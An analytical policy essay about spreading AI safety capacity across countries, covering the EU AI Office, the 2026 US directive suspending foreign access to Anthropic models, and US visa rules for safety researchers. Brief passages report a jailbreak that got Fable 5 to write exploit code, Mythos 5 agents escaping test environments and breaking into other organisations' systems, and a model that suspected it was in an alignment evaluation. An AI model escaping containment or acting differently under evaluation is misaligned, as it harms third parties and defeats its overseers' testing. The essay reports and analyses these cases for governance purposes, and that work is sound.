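The White House could stop the US centre's public reports with an instruction, and the centre lost a director after four days. Taking away the AI Office's powers would require the Commission to propose a repeal. Parliament would then have to agree, along with at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. An election in one country can't bring that about, so the AI Act in effect spreads political risk across 27 countries within a single institution.

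This protection has limits, since the EU took the Omnibus from proposal to law in eight months. That is fast for Brussels, but the process was still slow and public enough for opponents to organise, and it needed broad agreement. The AI Office's mandate is therefore much safer than that of the US centre, though its staff and budget are only a little safer.

The bigger weakness is that the Commission can leave its powers under the AI Act unused without anyone's approval. It also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so the same institution would fine OpenAI and bargain with Washington over tariffs. It could quietly drop an investigation in exchange for a trade concession, without any change to the text of the Act. Complaints and whistleblowers make this somewhat harder to hide. An independent agency with its own director and no role in trade would be a better guarantee of enforcement.

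Legal protection also slows institutions down. UK AISI, which has no statutory basis and relies on companies' cooperation, published its evaluation of Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The EU could not compel anyone until two years after the AI Act entered into force, and if the research exemption does exclude unreleased models, only another amendment or a court ruling would settle the matter. The European approach should still be more reliable than the British one if companies stop cooperating.

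By the test applied to the Asian and Canadian institutes, the EU has not replaced the work that the US centre dropped. Its new powers took effect on a timetable lawmakers set in the summer of 2024, before Trump's election. It has not published reports on new American models, and it may never publish much, because the rules on evaluations protect business secrets and bind outside experts to confidentiality. Testers in Ottawa or Tokyo might therefore learn from a European evaluation only that the model stayed on the market.

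The EU has added a legal right to examine models, which no safety institute has ever had, including the American one at its strongest. In the worked example, one country with a 10% risk of reversal did as well as five countries with 20% each, and the AI Act could plausibly make the EU the lower-risk location. But the example also assumed enough capacity to do the work, and 38 people who have yet to carry out a known evaluation under the Act are probably not enough. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the frontier companies, which would give European staff the experience they lack. It would also make them dependent on offices in California, where the American government could end the arrangement.

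## The 2026 interruptions of access to American frontier models

In the worked example, a 15% chance that the country with the frontier models would withhold them was enough to make spreading safety capacity worse than concentrating it. In June 2026 the US government did withhold two of the most capable models from all foreigners, for 18 days. Foreign safety institutes had trouble getting access before and after that order too, and the companies caused some of that trouble.

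### Objections and negotiations, April to early June

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the company itself decided who would get the model. Project Glasswing let chosen organisations use it to find and fix security flaws. According to The Next Web, the first were about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies, and British financial institutions joined later. UK AISI got the model for safety testing.

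At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies to the preview, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to security concerns and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power for so many users. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that computing power was "not a constraint" and that the company was still discussing new participants with the government. By mid-June about 200 organisations had the preview, so the objection delayed the expansion at most.

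The European Commission's difficulties that spring were mainly with Anthropic. Four or five meetings produced no agreement. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

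Commission officials then met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. That weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports.

ENISA still couldn't use the model because the two sides had not agreed on how to keep it secure once ENISA had it, according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Europe was therefore partly responsible for the last part of the delay. An agency with an approved secure facility could probably have started sooner, and perhaps tested the model before Washington intervened.

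### The June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Three days later, the company received a US government export control directive that required it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

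The directive did not require Anthropic to shut out Americans, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Constantin's (2026) *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview. It is unclear whether UK AISI did.

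Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, and the order was out of proportion to the danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that researchers from the US centre tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extremely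 strong.

The US government issued the directive because of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, but the directive shut British testers out of the repair. UK AISI had helped to test the safeguards before the launch and was one of the few outside teams with experience of testing them. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US centre is the only government tester that Anthropic names in its account of the repair.

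On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would at first limit its GPT-5.6 models to trusted organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes OpenAI's decision to pressure from the administration.

The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, computing power for testing, and staff to work alongside the testers. The US government therefore ended the dispute with better access than before, while foreign institutes got no comparable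 promise.

### A slow return, and a new request

Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 when the controls ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which international partners could have it. ENISA's access became public on 10 September, when a Commission spokesman confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5 and had already received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

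ENISA had waited about 100 days since the offer, and the directive was in force for only 18 of them. It isn't clear how much of the remaining delay came from Washington, Anthropic or ENISA's own security arrangements. By the time the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic had launched a successor, Mythos 5.1.

UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier.

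Politico reported a possible explanation on 24 September, two days after President Trump met Prime Minister Burnham at the United Nations. Politico said the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report.

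The reports don't establish whether Anthropic received that request before it launched Mythos 5.1. OpenAI was willing to share GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, possibly because the request came later, because the US government had already finished testing OpenAI's model, or because the companies had some choice.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

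Later test results support the Telegraph's report. By early December, UK AISI had published findings on GPT-6.2 Astra and on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that the Anthropic model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic had evidently resumed sharing models with the institute before launch. The findings on GPT-6 Astra, published the same month, are not evidence of a reversal, because the institute already had that model before the White House request became public.

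According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration has still not published its framework for frontier models, and it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing these models with foreign governments.

### Who had access

The table shows special access for testing and leaves out products that anyone could use, such as Fable 5 from 1 July. "Unknown" does not mean that an institution had no access.

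| | April to 11 June | 12–30 June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | July and August | September | October to early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview; Fable 5 before launch | No | Unknown, though it had tested Mythos 5 by early September | GPT-6 Astra, but not Mythos 5.1 before launch | GPT-6.2 Astra; Mythos 5.2 before launch |
| EU AI Office | No Mythos; the Commission got an OpenAI model | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
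| ENISA | An offer of Mythos, but no active access | No | Apparently still waiting for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5; GPT-6 Astra | Unknown |
| South Korea | No Mythos in April; later unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Japan | No Mythos in April; later unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Canada | No Mythos in April; later unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Singapore | No Mythos in April; later unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

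The entries for 12–30 June follow from the directive's wording, which covered every foreign national. A secret exemption for UK AISI is possible but seems unlikely, since Anthropic had disabled the models even for Americans. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing access to Mythos that month, but ENISA lost only an offer of access.

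### Orders, requests and company decisions

The US government used legal force only once, in June. Its objection in April, its pressure on OpenAI and its request in September were informal. Anthropic itself decided to keep Mythos from the public in April, and the decision to shut out Americans in June was also partly its own.

The decision on Mythos 5.1 is the hardest to classify. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to American organisations and that it was working with the government to expand access. This is consistent with a formal order, but also with a voluntary choice by the company to avoid another dispute with Washington.

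Companies have reason to be cautious even when nobody orders them to be. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) points out that the executive order of 2 June expressly creates no licensing requirement. The export controls came ten days later, and critics called them a licensing system by another name, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the resulting framework as "voluntary" in name only. Whether a company is acting on its own decision or under an order matters to foreign institutes, because a contract or a law may change a company's decision but can't override an American order.

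### The American reasons and the concerns in Seoul

The case for letting the US government test first is serious. Mythos Preview found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and an attacker who got such a model before defenders had fixed the flaws could do great damage. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A model or its findings could also leak from any additional recipient. The EU accepted part of this argument when it agreed to negotiate over secure access.

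Testing can also be dangerous. UK AISI reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5, after Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. A government that will share the blame for such an accident has reason to find out what a model can do before foreigners run it. If the American tests take only a few days, a foreign institute loses little by testing second.

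These arguments support a short delay for the most dangerous models much better than they support the June directive. The directive covered Fable 5, which was already on public sale, and treated British government testers the same as Chinese hackers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Lutnick's letter invoked "emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to the national security" of the United States. RUSI objects that the administration uses a classified threshold to decide which models need early government access, so outsiders can't check whether it applies the threshold fairly.

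Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the directive "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chip exports to China. Chatham House argues that restricting access for allied safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis. American officials don't accept this kind of dependence for themselves. In a memorandum published a week before the directive, the president insisted that no company should be able to switch off an AI system that American forces rely on.

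The Network's members discussed the restrictions when they met in Seoul in July. Delegates asked for earlier access to relevant information from the US government before any similar action. According to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026), Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, was also worried that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

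The delegates' request was modest and compatible with the American reasons for cutting off access. Even two days' notice would let testers finish their experiments and save the results. The main objection is that a warning could leak and set off a rush to use the model before the ban, but a few officials in allied governments could probably keep the secret.

### Agreements with companies

Japan's memorandum with Anthropic didn't get its AI safety institute access to Mythos in April, so a useful agreement would have to be more specific. Anthropic's promises to the US government are a good template because they cover the safeguards as well as the model and include staff and computing power.

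A foreign institute could ask for the same, with a fixed number of days before launch, notice of any interruption, and the right to keep and publish its results. The agreement would have to define "access" carefully, because people in the field still use the word differently. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that about 40 experts met in May to work on this problem.

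A company could also promise to challenge an order in court. Microsoft has promised this to its European customers in case a government orders it to suspend services. That wouldn't have helped UK AISI much in June, since a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than 18 days, but it could deter a longer ban.

While an agreement is in force, an institute can study the questions that most require access to an unreleased model: what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. After a cut-off, the institute would have only its saved transcripts and results, which it could still search for warning signs it missed the first time.

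Agreements with several companies are better than an agreement with one. In September, UK AISI could study GPT-6 Astra while it lacked access to Mythos 5.1. But a second American supplier does not help if an order covers every American company.

### Legal rights of access

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office the strongest legal right of access to models. In the spring, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU would use its powers under the Act to get Mythos if necessary once they began in August. ENISA had Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the powers began.

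Anthropic may have wanted to avoid a formal demand, but the end of the American controls is at least as good an explanation. Regnier publicly credited "constructive engagement" with the company, and ENISA, which received the model, has no power to make such a demand itself.

A company given conflicting orders by Washington and Brussels would probably obey Washington. Anthropic disagreed with the June directive but complied immediately, and a European fine would come months or years later.

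A legal right is especially useful for studying how companies behave. With internal documents, the AI Office can examine a developer's risk assessments, its incident records and how it monitors dangerous use. The office would still have those documents if the model became unavailable in Europe. They could show whether a company had followed its own safety procedures, but they couldn't replace experiments on the model.

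### Open-weight models

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from an institute that has already downloaded it. The unpublished American framework also doesn't restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), although the administration has other ways to restrict the use of Chinese models.

These models are enough for a lot of safety research. An institute can use them to develop ways of monitoring AI agents, study how a model represents information internally, and test whether further training removes its safeguards. It can also study how much more a model can do with good software around it. Some serious threats don't depend on having the newest model. RUSI's article mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model and custom software to automate most of an operation against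 about 30 targets in late 2025.

The June dispute shows both the value and the limits of this remedy. Since Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, a tester abroad could have studied that level of hacking ability without any American model. But testing Fable 5's safeguards required access to Fable 5. Open models have also come close to the frontier on only some hacking tests. The best closed models are still ahead at the most difficult kinds of exploitation, so a government that tested only open models would underestimate the next threat.

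### Domestic models

Interest in national AI models was growing before June, and the directive encouraged it. About 46 countries have put public money into some 135 such projects, according to *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). In Britain, a group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK plans what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

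After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, the Obama administration made its intelligence collection more transparent, but European distrust of American technology persisted for years. The June directive may have a similar effect even though it lasted only 18 days, because governments now know that an allied administration will use this power.

Most national projects aim to secure the use of AI, and few are meant to help safety research. But a cooperative domestic developer could give an institute the training data and versions of the model saved at every stage of training, which UK AISI doesn't get from American companies. Researchers could then study when a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive first appears, and which training methods prevent it. A mid-sized model would be good enough for many of these experiments and would cost a small fraction of the $500 billion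 that Leicht estimates for a joint frontier model.

A domestic model can't show what the best American models will do unless it is just as capable. But a country that tried to build one at the frontier would add a competitor to a race that many safety researchers want to slow down. Its government might also be as reluctant to publish the flaws of a national champion as Washington seems to be. For safety research, a modest, well-documented national model therefore looks like a better hedge than an expensive attempt to catch up.

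### Joint bargaining by middle powers

Middle powers could also negotiate for access as a group. The G7 leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" in June, and Kerry wants the United States to review leading models jointly with the G7 and the Network.

The most valuable concession might be a standing exemption for named safety institutes in any future export directive. In June, an exemption would have let UK AISI help check the repaired safeguards without giving foreign customers access. The institutes could offer to follow strict security rules in return. Washington has less reason to refuse this than to refuse general access for foreign companies.

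How much bargaining power these countries have is uncertain. The administration reportedly dropped its September request less than three weeks after it became public, which is encouraging, but the reason isn't known. British objections may have worked, the companies may have complained, or American testers may have finished their reviews.

A successful bargain would let the partners study nearly everything, including unreleased models, for as long as it lasted. Institutes outside the group would learn only what the partners published. Chatham House warns that a scheme for selected countries would increase fears of a gap between those with access and those without. Requiring the partners to publish non-sensitive results, as the signatories of the Paris Call have already promised to do, would reduce that problem with little downside.

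### How well the bottleneck model fits

The June directive matches the model's main assumption, since one government's decision cut off every other country at once. But a single order is weak evidence of how often to expect another. An order in a given term of government is three times as likely if the true risk is 30% as if it is 10%, so the directive makes the higher figure more plausible but doesn't establish it. In the worked example, spreading institutions across countries stopped being worthwhile at about 11%.

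The example overstates the damage because it assumes that withholding stops all work abroad for the whole period. The real ban covered only two models, and the directive was in force for about a fifth of the 84 days that Mythos 5 was the newest version of Mythos. Foreign institutes could meanwhile study older models and those of other companies. The version of the example in which they keep half their capacity, and have a 0.89 chance of meeting the threshold, describes 2026 better than the original, in which the chance is 0.76. But while the ban lasted, a team whose main task is to warn its government about the newest model lost much more than half its capacity.

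The model assumes that institutes in the producing country keep working as before when other countries lose access, which is too optimistic. The US centre kept testing, but in the same month officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models. Other countries therefore lost direct access and American findings at the same time. This weakens the case for the two-country split, which did well because the producing country could carry on alone. If that country's results became secret whenever it withheld its models, the chance that the rest of the world would have useful work to rely on would fall from 0.88 to about 0.76.

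The model doesn't include company decisions. ENISA's long wait began before any American order, and Anthropic and OpenAI treated UK AISI differently within about a week of each other. Gaps in access are therefore probably more frequent than the model assumes, but less complete, since companies don't all make the same choice.

The next ban could last longer. In June, American customers lost Fable 5 too, so they had a reason to want the dispute settled quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Once companies can shut out only foreigners, a similar order would disrupt Americans much less, and the government would be under less pressure at home to lift it.

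## Visa rules and where AI safety researchers work

If the US government restricts frontier models to the United States, a foreign researcher can try to move there to get access. That would not have worked in June 2026, when the export order also covered foreigners inside the country. At other times, moving is the obvious way to get close to the companies that build the models, but US visa policy has made it harder and more expensive since 2025.

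### The $100,000 fee

The H-1B is the main American work visa for foreign specialists. Most employers compete for it in a yearly lottery because Congress caps the number, but universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap.

In September 2025 President Trump issued an order raising the price of a new H-1B visa from between $2,000 and $5,000 to $100,000. According to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026), the order exempted renewals and people already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says the fee fell mainly on new hires who had to get their visa at a consulate abroad.

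The Secretary of Homeland Security could also exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. This discretion is itself a political risk. For example, Anthropic could not have counted on an exemption, because the defense secretary had declared it a supply chain risk.

Judges have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is lawful. In December 2025 one judge upheld it against a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce, ruling that Congress had given the president broad authority (Fortune, 2025). On 8 June 2026 another judge sided with 20 states and struck it down (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). Four days later the fee was back in force while an appeals court considered the government's request to halt that ruling (University of Michigan International Center,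 2026). The court rejected the request on 24 July (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

Trump extended the order for another year in September, although the government could not collect the $100,000 fee. The law firm Fredrikson does not expect the appeals court's final decision until 2027, and an appeal to the Supreme Court is likely if the government loses. An employer who recruited someone from London in the autumn of 2026 did not have to pay the fee, but might have to for a hire a year later.

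The administration is also trying a second route. In August 2026 it proposed a charge of $103,265 on every H-1B petition that counts toward the cap, on the grounds that the money would help pay for the immigration system. The proposal, Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), relies on a different law from the 2025 order, so a final defeat for the order would not necessarily stop it. The two fees would also fall on different people:

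| Type of hire | 2025 order (blocked) | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher abroad, hired by an AI company | Pays | Pays |
| Foreign student already in the US, hired by an AI company | Exempt | Pays |
| Researcher abroad, hired by a university or research non-profit outside the cap | Pays | Exempt |
| Renewal of an existing visa | Exempt | Exempt |

A company that offers multimillion-dollar packages can afford either fee, but for a small non-profit, $100,000 could be most of a junior researcher's yearly salary. The 2025 order therefore probably did more harm to independent evaluators than to the companies' safety teams. The 2026 proposal would burden the evaluators less, though they would still have to qualify as research organisations, which could be difficult for a group that mainly does advocacy.

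Some researchers can use the O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", instead of the H-1B. The O-1 has no cap, and the 2025 order did not apply to it. It suits someone with a strong publication record much better than a promising beginner.

### Students, travel bans and online speech

Foreign students often start their American careers through Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets graduates work temporarily on a student visa. The Department of Homeland Security has proposed that universities pay $70,000 for each student who takes part. In the summer of 2026, it also finalised a rule that would require foreign students to get federal approval to stay longer than four years, but a judge has temporarily blocked it (Hollingsworth 2026, *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities*). Many doctorates take five years or more, so many PhD students would need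 this approval to finish.

Travel bans affect fewer AI researchers, but those affected have fewer ways around them. From January 2026 the bans fully or partly covered 39 countries, including Iran and Nigeria but not India or China, which send by far the most students. An employer cannot get someone from a fully banned country a visa by paying for it.

The most direct precedent for a political shock to safety research is the use of US visa restrictions against people who work on online speech. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over what it called the censorship of American platforms. One was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner behind the EU's law on online platforms. The others ran organisations that study or oppose online hate and disinformation. The same month, the department told consular officers to check H-1B applicants' work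 histories for jobs in fields such as content moderation, fact-checking and online safety, and to refuse anyone they judged complicit in censorship.

These visa restrictions were not aimed at researchers who study whether AI systems can escape human control. But some AI safety researchers have worked in content moderation, and a consular officer may not distinguish "online safety" from "AI safety" on a CV. Officials at the EU's AI Office have a clearer reason to worry, because they also enforce a law that regulates American technology companies, and Breton was barred from visiting the United States over a law of that kind.

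### Fewer applications and fewer new students

The US issued about a third fewer H-1B visas in the first year of Trump's second term than in the year before. *美国H-1B签证发放量一年减少约三分之一 IBM等企业削减外籍员工签证担保* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, cites State Department data for this. It also reports that employers entered 211,600 valid registrations in the March 2026 lottery, down 38% from 343,981 a year earlier.

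These figures probably overstate the loss of talent. The fee began eight months into Trump's first year, so it can explain only part of the drop in visas. The count also omits people who switch from a student visa inside the United States, because they don't need a new visa from a consulate, and the fee gave employers a strong reason to hire them.

The lottery figures are also a poor measure of AI researchers' access to visas. Large outsourcing firms, which place foreign staff with American clients, cut their registrations sharply, with Infosys down to 759 and Tata Consultancy Services to 284, according to EconoTimes' *H-1B Registrations Fall at Infosys, TCS and Cognizant* (2026). The lottery also favoured better-paid jobs for the first time, which gave employers less reason to enter low-paid ones. Employers still used up the whole cap, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa update* (2026).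 The number of places filled therefore hardly changed, and a well-paid AI researcher's chances may have improved.

Student figures are more worrying, except those for doctoral students, who matter more for safety research. The Institute of International Education (IIE) counted 18% fewer new foreign students in the 2025/26 academic year than the year before. The number of master's students fell by 22%, but the number of doctoral students rose by 3% (Childs, 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year*). However, a PhD takes so long that doctoral enrollment can keep growing for a while after fewer people start one.

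The decline continued in the autumn of 2026. Hollingsworth reports that new foreign enrolment and total foreign graduate enrolment each fell by 15% in a survey of more than 800 institutions. Such early surveys are fairly reliable for these groups. The year before, IIE's *Fall Snapshot Key Findings 2025* (2025) reported a 12% fall in foreign graduate students and a 17% fall in new foreign students, and the full count later showed falls of 13% and 18%. If the 2026 survey is as accurate, American universities have about a quarter fewer foreign graduate students than two years earlier, and 30% fewer new foreign students.

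The number of graduates working through OPT still grew by 14% in 2025/26, because large classes from earlier years were finishing, before falling by 6% in autumn 2026. Employers may therefore not feel the full effect of today's smaller classes until about 2028.

Visa policy seems to be a main cause of the losses, since 88% of the institutions blamed the application process and 70% blamed travel restrictions. But these are the opinions of university staff, who also mentioned rising costs and competition from other countries. The losses were also uneven. In 2025/26 the number of Indian graduate students fell by 34% and the number of Chinese graduate students by only 5%, although both groups faced the same national rules on fees and length of stay.

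### Wanting to leave and leaving

In March 2025 the journal Nature asked American scientists among its readers whether they were considering leaving the country because of the Trump administration's disruption of science. More than 1,600 replied, and about 75% said yes. This is a weak basis for forecasting departures, because unhappy readers had more reason to reply and people can consider leaving without having a job offer or a definite plan. Cuts to research grants were also a major reason for the disruption, so any departures would not all be due to visas.

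A 2023 Canadian scheme is a better test of how many people want an alternative. It offered open work permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas, and applicants filled all the places within two days. But applying cost little, and someone with a good job in California could treat the permit as insurance.

*H-1B Visa Workers are Fed Up and Abandoning American Tech Jobs* (Bramwell, 2026) describes how fees and delays are pushing some staff at companies such as Google and IBM to leave the United States. *US is losing immigrant tech talent due to H-1B visa uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes workers who chose countries with more stable immigration laws. These reports show that some workers leave but give little idea of how many.

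Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later. The group had stayed through the first Trump administration and the pandemic, but most of them were well established by September 2025, and the new rules mainly affect people at the start of their careers. The American lead can shrink if fewer researchers arrive, even if few of those already there leave.

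The best causal evidence comes from earlier limits on the H-1B. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, the economist Britta Glennon compared how the 2004 cut in the cap, from 195,000 visas to 65,000, affected multinational companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers and those that had not. She also used later lotteries, which randomly decided which companies got their workers.

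Companies that lost access to visas hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. On average they added less than half a job abroad for each visa they failed to get, but the most international companies added nearly one. The effect was strongest in research-intensive work.

Companies may again be responding to US visa rules by moving work abroad. Reuters reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is moving to expand in India. *Green card, H-1B visa update* (Gooding, 2026) reports that IBM has stopped sponsoring visas and green cards for most roles in its consulting business, and has told affected staff they could work for IBM outside the United States or leave at the end of the year. IBM says its use of these visas had been declining for years, so the new rules may only have hastened the decision.

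Glennon's result offers limited encouragement for AI safety, because offshoring by American companies spreads people across countries without spreading much of the risk. A safety researcher whom Google moves from California to Toronto lives under another government but still depends on an American employer for salary, computing power and models. The June 2026 order applied to Anthropic's foreign staff wherever they worked.

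### Training programmes and conferences

None of these figures separates AI safety researchers from other specialists. AI safety is so small that it could lose a tenth of its people without a visible change in the H-1B data. It could also be doing better than AI as a whole, since many of its researchers are young and used to moving for short fellowships.

Training programmes are the best place to look for the effects of visa rules on where researchers work, because they bring in newcomers. MATS, one of the largest, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and has bases in Berkeley and London. ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that safety research requires, and LASR Labs, which runs group research projects, are both in London. All three were running before Trump's second term, so their British sites are not a response to his visa rules. The sites are still useful because a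 programme with desks and mentors already in London can move training places there within one application round.

A foreign site helps only people who can get into that country. In 2025, Anthropic advertised its fellowship for safety researchers as open to people with the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and it did not sponsor visas for the program. A Canadian who could not get an American visa could take part from home, but an Indian or Brazilian applicant without a work permit for any of the three countries was ineligible.

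Conferences have adapted more visibly. In 2025 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference where many safety researchers present their work, added a second site in Mexico City to its main meeting in San Diego, and its organisers gave visa problems as one reason. A separate event in Copenhagen let European authors present papers that NeurIPS had accepted. The additional sites preserve some personal contact of the kind that helped German academics find work abroad in the 1930s. But researchers at different sites are less likely to meet, and the conferences do not provide jobs.

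Researchers could tell whether visa rules are changing the field only if training programmes published, for each intake, how many people of each nationality they accepted, how many could not come because of visa problems, and where graduates worked a year later. The number who could not come would be the most valuable, because those people don't appear in any record of actual moves.

### Recruitment in Europe and Canada

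Other governments saw an opportunity in 2025. The largest offers were these:

| Scheme | Money | Target |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Choose Europe for Science | €500 million for 2025–2027 | No fixed number |
| Canada: recruitment of leading researchers | C$1.7 billion over about a decade | More than 1,000 researchers |
| UK: Global Talent Fund | £54 million over five years | 60 to 80 researchers, including team members |

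These are promises and targets, so they provide little evidence of how many people have moved because of the schemes. The British fund amounts to roughly £700,000 to £900,000 per recruit, counting team members, which is generous for an academic but modest compared with a pay package at an AI company. All three schemes cover many sciences, so they are more likely to recruit a chemist or a cancer researcher than someone who tests language models.

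Aix-Marseille University in France offered about 20 posts to researchers who felt threatened in the United States. It received around 300 applications, far more than it could afford to accept, and introduced its first eight recruits in June 2025. American mathematics departments similarly had few openings for Soviet émigrés in the 1990s.

Universities in other countries may gain more from students who never go to the United States. In the 2026 survey, 95% of American institutions expected foreign students to look elsewhere if the government limited OPT. These institutions have an interest in keeping the programme, but their prediction is plausible because the chance to work after graduation is a large part of what students pay for. The head of NAFSA, an association for international education, says some students are going to China.

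Britain is best placed to attract displaced AI safety researchers. It already has UK AISI, several training programmes and offices of the leading AI companies, and its Global Talent visa lets researchers change employers without a new sponsor. But if most of them go to London, the field will depend even more on the two countries that already dominate it. Canada's money would do more for diversification if some of it funded safety posts in Montreal or Toronto.

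### Why mobility and dispersal are different protections

A dispersed workforce already has jobs in several countries, so if one government turns against the field, researchers in the other countries can keep working. A mobile workforce may be concentrated in one place, but its members can leave after a shock and continue elsewhere if borders are open and posts are available. Dispersal means less contact between researchers and duplicated equipment every year, while mobility has few drawbacks until people need to move.

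In principle, researchers' ability to move abroad after a shock can protect safety work as much as spreading them across countries beforehand. In the worked example, capacity concentrated in one country had a 0.80 probability of meeting the threshold. If researchers could leave after a national reversal and take at least 0.4 of the world's capacity with them, only the common-cause shock, which also closes the destinations, would stop the work. The probability would then rise to 0.90, the same as when capacity was spread across five countries.

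If visa rules, pay or family ties reduce the share of people who can move from 0.4 to 0.35, too few emigrate to reach the threshold and the probability drops back to 0.80. The example leaves out the months a move takes, during which a dispersed field would already be at work, and the access to models that a testing team would lose by moving.

American visa limits make it harder for AI safety researchers to move between countries, mainly by restricting entry to the largest destination. If a British government cut UK AISI, its testers would find most of the suitable jobs in California, and a visa fee or a long wait at a consulate could push some of them out of the field. Foreign staff in the United States are still free to leave, but they may avoid even short trips abroad if they fear trouble getting back in. Those trips are how people build the contacts that make a later move possible.

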